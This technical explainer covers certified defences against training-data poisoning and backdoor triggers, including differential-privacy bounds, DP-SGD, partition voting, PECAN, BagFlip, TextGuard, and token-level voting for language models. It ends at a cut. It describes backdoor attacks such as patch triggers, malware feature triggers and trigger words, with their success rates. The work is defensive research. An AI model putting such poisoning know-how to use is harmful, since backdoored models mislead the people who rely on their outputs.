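A defender can add random noise to training so that no single example has much effect on which model training produces. This avoids having to track every set of weights an attacker could produce. Differential privacy puts a bound on that effect. Researchers introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. If a result is almost equally likely with or without someone's record, it reveals little about that person. The same property limits how much an attacker who controls the record can change the probability of any result.

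A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that are one change apart and every set S of models. The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the randomness in training. S could be the set of models that label a certain email "spam", so the guarantee also covers predictions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one change multiplies or divides the probability of that label by at most 1.105.

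The δ term allows for rare failures. An algorithm would still satisfy the definition if one example determined the whole model with probability δ and had no effect otherwise. Defenders therefore keep δ small, for example at 0.00001.

An altered example counts as one change if ε covers replacing an example, and as two if it covers only insertions and deletions.

### From one change to many

An attacker who makes r changes moves from the original dataset to the poisoned one in r steps, and the definition applies to each step. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome on the original data and P₁, P₂ and so on its probability after each change. The first two steps give P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε P₂ + δ. Substituting the second into the first gives P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ. After r steps,

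P₀ ≤ e^(rε) P_r + δ(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This weaker guarantee for several changes is called group privacy. The factor in front of P_r grows exponentially with r, so the guaranteed minimum for P_r shrinks exponentially. The table uses ε = 0.1 and an outcome that has a 50% probability on the original data.

| Changes r | Lowest possible probability if δ = 0 | Added term if δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
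| 1 | 45.2% | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 18.4% | 0.00016 |
| 50 | 0.34% | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.002% | 2.1 |

At 100 changes, the added term exceeds 1. The inequality then holds for any two probabilities and guarantees nothing.

### How far an attacker can lower the cost

Ma and colleagues use group privacy to bound an attacker's expected cost. The attacker knows the dataset, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise drawn during training. The cost might be the distance between the model's weights and the attacker's target weights, or the model's loss on chosen inputs, measured against the attacker's target labels.

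If a cost is never negative, its expected value equals the area under the curve of the probability that the cost exceeds a, plotted against a. With δ = 0, one change can lower each of these probabilities, and therefore the area, by a factor of at most e^ε. After r changes, the expected cost is still at least e^(−rε) times its original value, so cutting it by a factor of t takes at least (1/ε) ln t changes. For t = 10, that is at least 3 changes at ε = 1 and 24 at ε = 0.1.

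The second half of the theorem covers attackers who want to raise a quantity, such as the loss on a test set. That quantity can grow by a factor of at most e^(rε). Which half gives the stronger result depends on the attack. Suppose a clean model gives an input the attacker's chosen label in 1% of training runs, and the attacker wants to raise that to 90.1%. The probability of failure has to fall from 99% to 9.9%, a factor of ten, which takes at least 24 changes at ε = 0.1 under the first half. The probability of success has to grow by a factor of 90.1, which takes at least 46 changes under the second half.

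A positive δ weakens the bound, which then also requires the cost to have a known maximum. Suppose the expected cost on clean data is half the maximum, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. Reducing the expected cost to a tenth of its clean-data value takes at least 24 changes. With δ = 0, no number of changes can bring a positive expected cost to zero, but with this δ the bound rules that out only up to 85 changes.

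### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how close a real attacker could come to the bound. They targeted two linear methods, logistic regression and ridge regression, made private by adding either a random term to the training objective or noise to the finished weights. The attacker chooses which examples to alter, then improves them step by step using the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to their contents.

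The attacks worked when they could alter enough examples. In a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker wanted a private classifier with ε = 0.1 to label ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. Altering 20 to 100 records brought the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a coin flip. The attacks succeeded against both kinds of noise. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, altering 100 records substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines at ε = 1.

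Yet the costs stayed well above the theoretical minimum. In a test with 317 artificial data points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to pull the model's weights towards a chosen target. The average cost was 3.43 when the attacker altered ten points and 1.20 when it altered all 317. Under the bound, 317 changes could have cut the original cost by a factor of more than ten trillion.

Ma and colleagues suggest two explanations. The bound uses only the privacy guarantee, so a bound designed for the particular learner might be tighter. A better attack than theirs may also exist. A further obstacle with this cost function is that noise scatters the weights around the target even if the attacker has written the entire dataset.

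### A certificate for one prediction

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels over the randomness of training. With δ = 0, the lead-over-sensitivity argument, with log-probabilities as the scores, shows that the winner stays ahead for every

r < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

With p₁ = 0.90, p₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, as before, the radius is 14 changes.

The same privacy guarantee can prove more. The probability of getting any label other than the winner is 1 − p₁, and it also grows by a factor of at most e^(rε). The winner therefore keeps a probability of at least 1 − e^(rε)(1 − p₁), which is more than the runner-up's maximum of e^(rε)p₂ for every

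r < (1/ε) ln(1/(1 − p₁ + p₂)).

In the example, this raises the radius from 14 to 18. The defender can compute both values and use the larger.

For a positive δ, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, combine the first argument with group privacy and get

r < (1/(2ε)) ln((p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)).

If δ = 0, the radius grows without limit as p₂ approaches zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this formula certifies at most 46 changes, even if training always produces the same label.

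All of these certificates concern the most likely label over many training runs, which a single released model may not output. With p₁ = 0.90, one run in ten gives another label even on clean data. After 18 changes, the same label is still the most likely, but its probability may have fallen to 39.5%, so most models trained on the poisoned data could output another label without contradicting the certificate.

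The defender has to estimate p₁ and p₂ by training many models with fresh noise and counting their predictions, as in bagging. If 1,000 models all agree, the confidence bounds from the bagging example are 0.982 for p₁ and 0.018 for p₂. With δ = 0, the better formula then certifies 33 changes at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 1. Each tenfold increase in the number of models would add about 23 changes at ε = 0.1, provided the models still all agree.

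Using many models also weakens the privacy that the noise was meant to provide. Xie and colleagues point out that the standard rule for combining private results adds up the ε of every model. A thousand models with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 100, which is too high to protect anyone's records in practice. The robustness certificate is unaffected because it uses only the guarantee for a single run.

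### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Most differentially private neural networks use DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Each training step has four parts:

1. The algorithm puts each training example into a batch independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes the gradient for each example in the batch separately and clips it, meaning that it shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C.
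3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC.
4. It updates the weights with the result.

With clipping, an inserted example can shift the sum by at most C, however extreme its content. The noise hides much of that shift, and most batches don't include the example. Small effects still accumulate over thousands of steps, so the defender adds them up using a calculation called privacy accounting. A looser calculation gives a smaller radius for the same trained models.

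The simplest approach is to compute an ε and a δ for one change to the data over all of training, then use group privacy to extend them to r changes. This loses precision twice, first in summarising thousands of training steps as a single pair of numbers and then in extending that pair to r changes.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, tried to avoid both losses. They used Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of a power of the ratio between two probability distributions instead of the ratio's largest value. The power is a parameter α greater than 1. If the Rényi bound for a given α is ρ, an event with probability P on one dataset and P′ on the other satisfies

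P ≤ (e^ρ P′)^((α − 1)/α).

The bounds for successive steps add up, and the inequality can be used directly in a certificate. It limits how far the winner's probability can fall and how far the runner-up's can rise. A search then finds the largest r at which the winner stays ahead.

Liu and colleagues also computed the effect of r changes directly, instead of applying group privacy r times. A batch contains at least one of r inserted examples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r, and they substituted this probability for q in the standard formula for one inserted example.

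They trained 1,000 models on the full MNIST training set and did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 models, each on 10,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at an attack size of 80, counting an altered image as two changes. The other methods they tried, including DPA and bagging, reached at most 27.23%. The median radius was 56% larger than with bagging, and the largest was 130% larger.

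They also tried averaging the models' class scores instead of counting their top labels. Counting labels gave larger radii when the models were moderately confident, and averaging gave larger ones when they were very confident. More noise raised the largest radii but lowered clean accuracy.

### Several poisoned examples in one batch

The proof of those radii contains an error. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the formula Liu and colleagues used assumes that inserted examples shift the sum by at most C in total. This is true for one inserted example, but r of them in the same batch can shift the sum by rC. The proof accounted for the higher chance of drawing a poisoned batch but not for this larger shift.

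The problem is clearest for very large attacks. As r grows, the chance that a batch contains a poisoned example approaches 1, so further increases in r hardly change the formula's result. With enough noise, the formula would certify a prediction against any number of inserted examples, even though those examples could eventually dominate every batch.

The corrected version keeps the probability 1 − (1 − q)^r but divides the noise level σ by r. This is valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch with at least one poisoned example as if it contained all r. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, each batch had about 128 of the 60,000 images. With 80 inserted images, about 14% of batches would contain exactly one of them and just over 1% would contain more, but the correction still reduces the noise level from 3 to 0.0375.

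The reported 52.21% therefore has no valid proof, but it may be close to the correct value. When the noise is large, the average number of poisoned examples per batch matters most. At an attack size of 80, that average is 0.171, and the faulty formula in effect uses 0.157. At 469, the error is serious because the average is 1.00 and the formula uses 0.63.

### Exact accounting with privacy profiles

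The 2026 paper replaces both versions with a calculation based on privacy profiles. An algorithm can satisfy differential privacy for many pairs of ε and δ, since a larger ε allows a smaller δ. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest δ for each ε, including negative values of ε. A certificate can then use whichever pair works best for the given probabilities.

Write δ(ε) for the profile of a given attack size. The prediction stays the same if

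max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is a lower bound on the winner's probability after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability of getting any label except the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be more likely than the runner-up. The improvement from 14 changes to 18 in the earlier example is a special case in which the best ε for the winner is negative.

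To compute the profile for DP-SGD, the defender considers every possible number of poisoned examples in a batch, weights each number by its probability, and assumes that each poisoned example can shift the sum by up to C. A numerical method then combines all the training steps. For an attack of size r, the defender repeats this for each of the r + 1 ways to divide the changes between insertions and deletions, and the certificate must hold in every case. This gives larger radii than using a single profile that covers the worst of all cases. For DP-SGD, the result is also tight, in that proving a larger radius would require information about the model's behavior beyond its label probabilities.

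When the noise is large and the batches are a small share of the data, a simple formula comes close to the exact result. Over T steps, r inserted examples can push the weights by up to qrT clipped gradients on average. The random noise grows only as σ√T because the draws partly cancel out. The attack can therefore shift the outcome by about qr√T/σ standard deviations, and the prediction holds for roughly

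r < σ(z(p₁) − z(p₂))/(2q√T),

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

The MNIST experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* use σ = 3 and batches of about 128 images for eight passes through the data, or 3,750 steps. If 1,000 models agree on a label, the simple formula gives a radius of about 48. For the same models, one change has an ε of about 0.14 at δ = 0.00001, and the group-privacy formula certifies only 14 changes. A larger δ would narrow the difference but not remove it.

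Longer training reduces the radius because the poisoned examples can influence the model at every step. Increasing the number of passes from eight to 15 lowers the radius from about 48 to about 35. The defender has to weigh this reduction against the accuracy that longer training might add.

### Comparison with votes over disjoint parts

Privacy profiles can also describe DPA, which makes it easier to compare with DP-SGD. Suppose a label is predicted by picking one of the k parts at random and using only the base model trained on it. Inserting or deleting r examples changes at most r parts, so the probability of any label changes by at most r/k, which corresponds to differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = r/k. The winner loses at most r/k and the runner-up gains at most r/k, which gives DPA's usual radius of half the vote gap, apart from ties. Under DPA, an example can have an unlimited effect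 on the model trained on its part but none on the others, whereas under DP-SGD it can have a small effect on every model.

The 2026 paper tested both on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates do not cover the pretraining data. The network normally rescales its internal values using statistics of the current batch, which would let one example affect how the network processes the others. To prevent this, the DP-SGD models keep the statistics from pretraining.

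The paper compares DP-SGD with DPA, which uses 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 parts on MNIST. A unanimous DPA vote certifies up to 50 insertions with 100 parts, 75 with 150 and 100 with 200. When 1,000 models agree, the simple formula gives DP-SGD a radius of about 48 on MNIST and 43 on CIFAR-10, so its largest radii in these settings are close to those of DPA with 100 parts. The paper claims an improvement over Rényi accounting, but not a general advantage over DPA.

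DPA needs far less training for a radius of this size because its 100 base models each train on 1% of the data. Its certificate also has no failure probability. With DP-SGD, the defender has to train enough models on the full dataset to estimate p₁ and p₂. The advantages of DP-SGD are that each model learns from all the examples, though through noisy gradients, and that the proof does not require repeatable training. The same profiles can also be combined with noise on the test input to cover an attacker who changes both the training data and that input.

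### Malicious users in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on users' devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to some users. They train it on their own data and send back the changes to its weights, and the server averages these updates. A malicious user can poison any number of local examples, or skip training and send an arbitrary update. Partition votes do not fit this setting, because every user's update influences everyone else's training through the shared model.

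User-level differential privacy handles this by treating all of one user's data as a single unit. The server clips each user's update to a fixed maximum length, sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise. The bound on a user's effect is therefore the same whether they poison ten examples or a thousand, and multiplying a malicious update by 50 does not raise it. The server must be honest, since it does the clipping and adds the noise.

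The certificates also apply when r is the number of malicious users. Xie and colleagues tested them on distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones with 200 users, 20 of whom took part in each round. They estimated the label probabilities from 1,000 complete training runs. The largest certified number of malicious users was about four, or 2% of the total, reached at ε = 0.63. The model's clean accuracy was still 97% at that noise level.

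The limit of four comes mainly from δ, which they set to 0.0029 because there were only 200 users. With these values, their formula cannot certify more than four malicious users even if every training run gives the same label. A smaller δ would raise this limit, but keeping ε the same would require more noise.

Reducing ε increases the certified radius as long as the models remain confident, but the extra noise eventually narrows the gap between p₁ and p₂, which can shrink the radius. The best ε was about 0.15 for distinguishing aeroplanes from birds and about 0.22 for classifying tweets as positive or negative, both much lower than for the digits. When users had very different kinds of data, the shared model was less accurate and the certificates tolerated fewer attackers. Models with the same ε but different clipping rules had different certified accuracy, and no rule was best on all three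 datasets.

Xie and colleagues also extended Ma and colleagues' attack-cost bound to federated learning. The cost can be the model's loss on inputs with a backdoor trigger, measured against the attacker's target label. This loss is usually high for a clean model, and the bound limits how far a given number of malicious users can reduce it. Unlike the certified number of users, this guarantee improved whenever ε decreased. They found that the bound was generally close to the measured cost when there were few attackers or the attack was strong, so it was tighter than in the earlier tests on linear models.

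A second version counts poisoned examples instead of malicious users. Each user runs DP-SGD on their own device, and the guarantee covers changes to single examples anywhere in the system. Since an example belongs to only one user, the shared model's ε is the largest ε of any user, not the sum. This version requires even malicious users to follow the training procedure and add the noise, which is plausible only if they run a fixed program they cannot alter. A user-level guarantee also covers single examples with the same ε and δ. Deriving a user-level guarantee from an example-level one requires group privacy over all of a user's examples, so an ε of 0.1 per example becomes 50 for a user with 500 examples.

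## Certificates when the attacker also changes the test input

The certificates so far assume that the attacker can change the training data but not the test input. A backdoor attacker changes both. Write D for the clean training set and D′ for the poisoned one, x for the clean input and x′ for the same input with the trigger. If DPA computes a radius of at least r on x′, and the attacker made at most r changes to the training data, then

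f(D′, x′) = f(D, x′).

The triggered input gets the label that an ensemble trained on clean data would give it. That label is wrong if the trigger alone fools the clean ensemble. This can happen because an attacker can often flip a model's prediction with a small change to the input, without poisoning any training data. DPA does not prevent such evasion attacks.

The defender must also compute the radius from the triggered input x′. A trigger can change the votes of base models trained on clean data, so adding one may reduce an image's radius from 20 to 2. The defender can compute the radius after receiving x′, but not in advance for unseen triggers. Certified accuracy on clean test images therefore does not indicate accuracy on triggered ones.

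*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2023) measured the problem on EMBER, a malware-detection dataset with 600,000 training examples. The attacker altered 600 harmless programs so that a model would learn to treat certain values of three features as a sign of harmless software, then gave malware the same values. An undefended network classified 67.16% of the triggered malware as harmless. The paper then tested DPA with 3,000 parts, accepting only predictions with a radius of at least 1,200 insertions or deletions, enough to cover 600 alterations. A prediction needs a vote of at least 2,700 to 300 to reach that radius, but DPA still labelled 33.91% of the triggered malware as harmless by such a margin.

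DPA's theorem holds for every one of these errors, so 3,000 models trained on clean data would have mislabelled the same triggered programs. Some of the programs might be classified as harmless even without the trigger, since 15.74% of the clean test set was also mislabelled with a radius that large. The trigger probably accounts for most of the other errors, as each base model was trained on only 200 programs and its predictions may have been easy to change.

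### Two budgets

A joint certificate limits the attacker in two ways. The attack size r bounds the changes to the training data, and a second limit bounds how far the trigger can move the input, for instance by the number of pixels it changes. The certificate then proves that

f(D′, x′) = f(D, x)

for every D′ and x′ within those limits. The right-hand side now contains neither poison nor trigger. The second limit is necessary because an attacker who could replace the whole image could turn a picture of a truck into a picture of a ship.

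As with poisoning alone, the defender does not need the clean data. If the triggered input x′ is within three features of the clean input x, then x is also within three features of x′, so a certificate computed from the poisoned dataset and x′ also covers the clean dataset and x. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their method.

### Checking each base model against the trigger

PECAN, the method in that paper, trains base models on disjoint parts of the training data, as DPA does. For each model, it then runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted trigger can change the model's vote on the given input. If the verifier finds no proof, PECAN counts that vote as controlled by the attacker.

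Let a(c) be the number of verified votes for the winning class c, a(c′) the number for a rival, and u the number of base models whose votes the verifier could not confirm. In the worst case, the trigger turns all u of these votes to the rival, and each poisoned example moves one more vote from the winner to the rival. The prediction therefore stays the same if, for every rival c′,

2r ≤ a(c) − a(c′) − u − [c′ < c].

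Suppose 50 base models vote 40 to 10 for "truck" over "ship", and "truck" wins ties. DPA gives a radius of 15. If the verifier confirms 36 of the "truck" votes and eight of the "ship" votes, the other six are counted for "ship", and the joint radius is (36 − 8 − 6)/2 = 11. A joint radius of zero still guarantees that the trigger alone cannot change the prediction.

The paper's formula compares the winner only with the runner-up in the ordinary vote. This is correct for two classes, but with more classes the certified radius can be too large. Suppose "cat" has ten verified votes, "dog" has five unverified votes and "deer" has four verified votes. With "dog" as the rival, the formula gives a radius of two. But a trigger could turn the five "dog" votes into "deer" votes, giving "deer" nine. A single poisoned example could then switch one vote from "cat" to "deer", and "deer" would win 10 to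 9. Checking every rival gives the correct radius of zero.

For EMBER, Zhang and colleagues used a verifier called CROWN-IBP, which bounds the values that each part of a network can take over all permitted inputs. These bounds are often too wide, so the researchers trained the base models in a way that keeps the bounds narrow. PECAN then labelled 2.19% of the triggered malware as benign with a certificate. By the theorem, the clean ensemble would also have mislabelled those programs without the trigger.

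PECAN abstained often, issuing no certificate for 68.35% of the triggered malware and 56.42% of the clean test set. Without the option to abstain, it missed 25.47% of the triggered malware, slightly less than the 28.74% missed by the best uncertified defence in the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a BadNets attack that put an 8 × 8 pixel patch on 20 of the 10,000 training images in a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 95.54% of triggered images against an undefended network, 6.21% against DPA and 0.87% against PECAN. However, PECAN gave a correct label with a certificate to only 22.86% of triggered images. On MNIST, DPA and PECAN both cut the success rate from 84.93% to 0.46%. The two methods were identical there because Zhang and colleagues had tuned the verifier to a setting at which it has no effect, so the MNIST result is evidence for partition voting but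 not for the verifier.

Verification is also slow on larger networks. With a stronger verifier, PECAN took 42 minutes to certify one small photograph using 100 standard-sized networks.

### Noise that has to hide whole images

Randomized smoothing can cover poisoning and triggers without a verifier. RAB, which Weber, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds Gaussian noise to the training images, trains many models on different noisy copies and predicts the most common label. Its guarantee limits the total distance between the clean and poisoned images, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in pixel values. For noise with standard deviation σ and label probabilities p₁ and p₂, smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies distances up to

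σ(z(p₁) − z(p₂))/2,

where z is the same function as in the approximate radius for DP-SGD.

This distance grows quickly when the attacker can rewrite images. If each of a pixel's three colour values runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.7, and doing the same to a whole CIFAR-10 image is a distance of 55. Even with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, certifying a distance of 55 requires a σ of about 24. Noise 24 times as large as the full range of a colour value would leave nothing to learn from.

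RAB's guarantee is small at usable noise levels. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) put the total distance it can certify on CIFAR-10 at three or less. An attacker could reach that limit by rewriting three pixels in the entire dataset, or by moving each of the 50,000 images by about 0.013. Adding a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels to 100 black images changes the dataset by a distance of 52.

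Researchers also disagree about whether RAB covers the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd count it as a defence against changes to both the training data and the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists it among methods whose notion of robustness does not cover changes to both at once.

### BagFlip

Bagging reduces the amount of poisoning that noise must mask, because most subsamples contain few poisoned examples or none. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise. Each base model trains on a random subsample, and each feature in the subsample and the test input switches to a different random value with a fixed probability. The certificate covers an attacker who alters up to r training examples and the test input, with a limit on the number of features changed in each. It does not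 cover inserted or deleted examples.

Suppose a trigger turns one black pixel white in a black-and-white image, and the noise flips each pixel with probability 20%. That pixel is then white in 20% of the noisy copies of the clean image and in 80% of the noisy copies of the triggered one. Suppose also that there are two classes, and the classifier predicts the winner on 90% of the noisy copies of the clean image. In the worst case, it predicts the other class only on copies where the trigger pixel is white. The trigger makes those copies four times as common, so the other class rises from 10% to 40%, and the winner stays ahead with 60%.

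With 5% noise, copies with a white pixel become 19 times as common, and the winner's guaranteed share falls from 90% to about 5%. That share would need to start above 97.4% for the winner to stay ahead. MNIST models can tolerate 20% noise, but Zhang and colleagues had to lower it to 5% on CIFAR-10 and EMBER to keep the models accurate. The lower noise led to poor certified accuracy on both datasets.

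On MNIST with a one-pixel trigger, BagFlip certified some predictions with up to 1.63% of the training images altered, or roughly 980 images. PECAN with 3,000 parts had higher certified accuracy when up to 0.63% of the images were altered, but certified nothing beyond 0.98%. The comparison favours BagFlip because its attacker could change only one pixel in each altered training image, while PECAN's attacker could rewrite the images completely.

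BagFlip also needed eight hours to prepare a table of certified radii, whereas PECAN uses a formula. Because BagFlip estimates probabilities from a sample of models, its failure probability covers only a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender has to train new models.

### Combining partitions with noise on the input

A defender can instead keep DPA's disjoint parts and add noise only to make the models robust to the trigger. A theorem in the 2026 paper on privacy profiles gives the joint guarantee. The defender predicts the label most likely to result from picking one of the k parts at random, adding Gaussian noise to the test input and running that part's base model.

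Without the noise, DPA's privacy profile is r/k for every ε of zero or more, as before. Let δ_noise(ε) be the profile of the noise for the largest permitted trigger. The profile of the combination is

δ(ε) = r/k + (1 − r/k) × δ_noise(ε).

With probability r/k, the random pick lands on a changed part, and the proof assumes the attacker then decides the outcome. Otherwise the base model is clean, so the attacker can use only the trigger, and the noise limits its effect. The paper counts an altered example as one change, but with DPA's usual hash the same alteration must count as two.

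The defender can put this profile into the certification rule for privacy profiles. For Gaussian noise, the rule has a closed form. Let q = r/k, let t be the length of the trigger divided by the noise's standard deviation, and let Φ(v) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below v. After the attack, the winner's probability is at least

(1 − q) × Φ(z(1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − q)) − t),

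and the runner-up's is at most

1 − (1 − q) × Φ(z(1 − p₂/(1 − q)) − t).

Take 100 parts, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, with ten changes to the training data and a trigger half as long as the noise's standard deviation. Then q is 0.1, and (1 − p₁)/(1 − q) is 0.111. The value of z(0.889) is 1.22, subtracting t leaves 0.72, and Φ(0.72) is 0.764. Multiplying by 0.9 gives the winner at least 68.8%. The same steps give the runner-up at most 22.3%, so the certificate holds. Longer triggers leave room for fewer poisoned examples:

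| Trigger length, in standard deviations of the noise | Largest certified r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.5 | no certificate |

These radii treat p₁ and p₂ as known. Estimating them from noisy copies of the input lowers the radii somewhat.

The paper reports joint certificates on CIFAR-10 with 100 parts and on MNIST with 100 and 130 parts. It also reports them for models trained with DP-SGD, combining DP-SGD's profile with the noise numerically. It plots certified accuracy against r for triggers of several lengths. The number of parts limits the radius to 50 changes on CIFAR-10 and 65 on MNIST, about 0.1% of each training set.

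The triggers are also faint. One of the MNIST experiments with DP-SGD uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a trigger of length 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a trigger can change each pixel of a 3 × 3 patch by only 0.07. Turning a single pixel from black to white takes a trigger of length 1, five times the permitted amount, so these certificates do not cover a visible patch like the one in BadNets.

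### Dividing the features

Visible triggers usually change a few features by a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, feature partition aggregation, suits this case because it doesn't depend on the size of each change. Every base model trains on all the examples but uses only its own share of the features. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd assign pixels to the models in turn, so that each model gets pixels from all over the picture.

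An attacker who controls one pixel position can then affect only one base model, even if they change that pixel in every training image and in the test image. The radius has the same formula as in DPA, but r now counts features. A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input counts once. This fits settings such as sensor networks in which each sensor supplies one feature. Tampering with one sensor can alter every training example, which is more than any certificate based on counting examples can cover.

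The results below use a run-off for the two image datasets and an ordinary vote for the other two. The median covers the whole test set, including misclassified inputs, which rank below every radius.

| Dataset | Number of features | Median radius (features) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% |
| Weather (temperature to within 3 °C) | 128 | 4 | 76.1% |
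| Ames (house price to within 15%) | 352 | 3 | 65.5% |

With more base models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 41.0% against an attacker who controls any 25 pixel positions. That attacker could change 1.25 million pixels across the 50,000 training images, whereas RAB's certificate covers changes to about three pixels.

The certificate depends on the attacker changing the same features throughout. It does not cover inserted or deleted examples, and its main version assumes the labels are correct. A patch that moves around the image uses up the budget quickly, because every position it touches counts toward the budget.

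Zhang and colleagues tested these limits. Against the 8 × 8 patch on CIFAR-10, a radius of 64 pixels requires a lead of 128 votes. Each of their 256 base models saw four pixels and could do little better than guess, and the method certified nothing. On EMBER, where the trigger was always the same three features, the method outperformed PECAN and missed only 0.72% of the triggered malware. When the attacker used three different triggers of three features each, the share of triggered malware with a correct, certified label fell from 34.28% to 13.07%, compared with 36.74% for PECAN.

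### Dividing text by words

Unlike pixels, words have no fixed positions, so an attacker can insert a trigger word anywhere in a sentence. TextGuard, which Pei, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text classifiers, solves this by using a hash function to assign words to groups. Each base model trains only on its own group's words from every text, and the defender splits the test input in the same way.

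Suppose the trigger is the meaningless word "cf" and the defender uses nine groups. The hash always puts "cf" in the same group, so eight of the nine base models never receive it, either in training or in the test input. A trigger with e different words can affect at most e models. If the trigger is the attacker's only change, a vote gap of more than 2e guarantees that the prediction stays the same, no matter how many training texts contain the trigger.

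Splitting the words among models does not limit the damage from false labels. If an attacker adds "cf" to a negative film review and relabels it as positive, all nine models receive a share of its words with the wrong label. A defender therefore also has to bound the effect of relabelled texts. A trigger that is a writing style rather than a set of fixed words can also reach every group. Using more groups lets the defence tolerate longer triggers but leaves each model with fewer words.

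Dividing the examples can also help with text, though without a joint guarantee. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), a variant of DPA worked best of several defences against backdoors whose poisoned texts keep their correct labels. Its main drawback was having to train k separate classifiers.

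## Certificates for generated text and for learned policies

A classifier picks one label from a short list, while a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each choice depending on the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers. Ghitu and Wicker adapt partition voting to language models. They split the fine-tuning data into disjoint parts, as in DPA, fine-tune one copy of a model on each part, and have the copies vote on every token.

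A token's radius holds only while the text before it stays the same, so the usual radius does not apply directly to generated text. Suppose the third token of an answer has a radius of two and the fourth has a radius of nine. Three changes to the training data might replace the third token. The base models would then predict the fourth token from different preceding text, and its radius of nine would no longer apply.

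Treating each complete answer as a class would avoid this problem, but base models seldom write the same 100 tokens. The votes would scatter over answers that differ only in wording, so the vote gap would usually be close to zero.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. Let F(D, x) be the next token that the ensemble writes after the text x when its training data are D. The token is stable at attack size r if

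F(D′, x) = F(D, x) for every D′ within r changes of D,

and it is valid with respect to a harmful token t if

F(D′, x) ≠ t for every D′ within r changes of D.

Stability is the ordinary pointwise certificate, which guarantees that the token stays the same. Validity allows the token to change, as long as it does not become t. Both certificates count an altered example as two changes to the training set.

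The right guarantee depends on the text. In a laboratory procedure, changing "2.3 g" to "2.2 g" could ruin the result, so the defender wants stability. In cleaning advice, the answer can begin with "You should" or "To clean", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. An attacker might need very few changes to the training data to alter the opening words and many more to produce the dangerous advice.

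Validity requires the defender to list the harmful outputs in advance. A certificate against one dangerous sentence does not cover paraphrases of it.

### The cheapest way to a chosen token

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), the paper's method, computes how many changes an attacker would need to make for a chosen token to win the vote. Suppose 20 base models vote on an agent's next action, and the harmful choice is "delete", which loses ties.

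| Token | Votes on the received data | After one change | After five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| read | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| delete | 3 | 3 | 8 |

One change can make "read" win, so the ordinary DPA radius is zero. To make "delete" win, the attacker has to overtake both "search" and "read". This takes the fewest changes if each one moves a vote to "delete" from whichever token is currently ahead. After four changes, "delete" has seven votes and the other two share 13, so one of them still has at least seven and wins. A fifth change makes "delete" win. The choice is therefore valid against any four changes, although it is not stable against one.

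In general, r changes can make token t win exactly when

sum over c ≠ t of max(0, n_c − n_t − r + [c beats t in a tie]) ≤ r.

After r changes, t has at most n_t + r votes. Each term counts the votes a rival must lose to fall behind that total, and r changes can remove at most r votes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) had already proved this rule in *COPA* for agents that choose actions in a game.

The algorithm printed in Ghitu and Wicker's paper wrongly adds the target token's existing votes to its result. For a vote of 8 to 3, it returns six as the number of votes that must change for the minority token to win, but three are enough. The error has no effect when no base model votes for the target, which is probably the usual case for harmful tokens. It is unclear whether the code used in the experiments contains the same error.

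### Sequences, phrases and conversations

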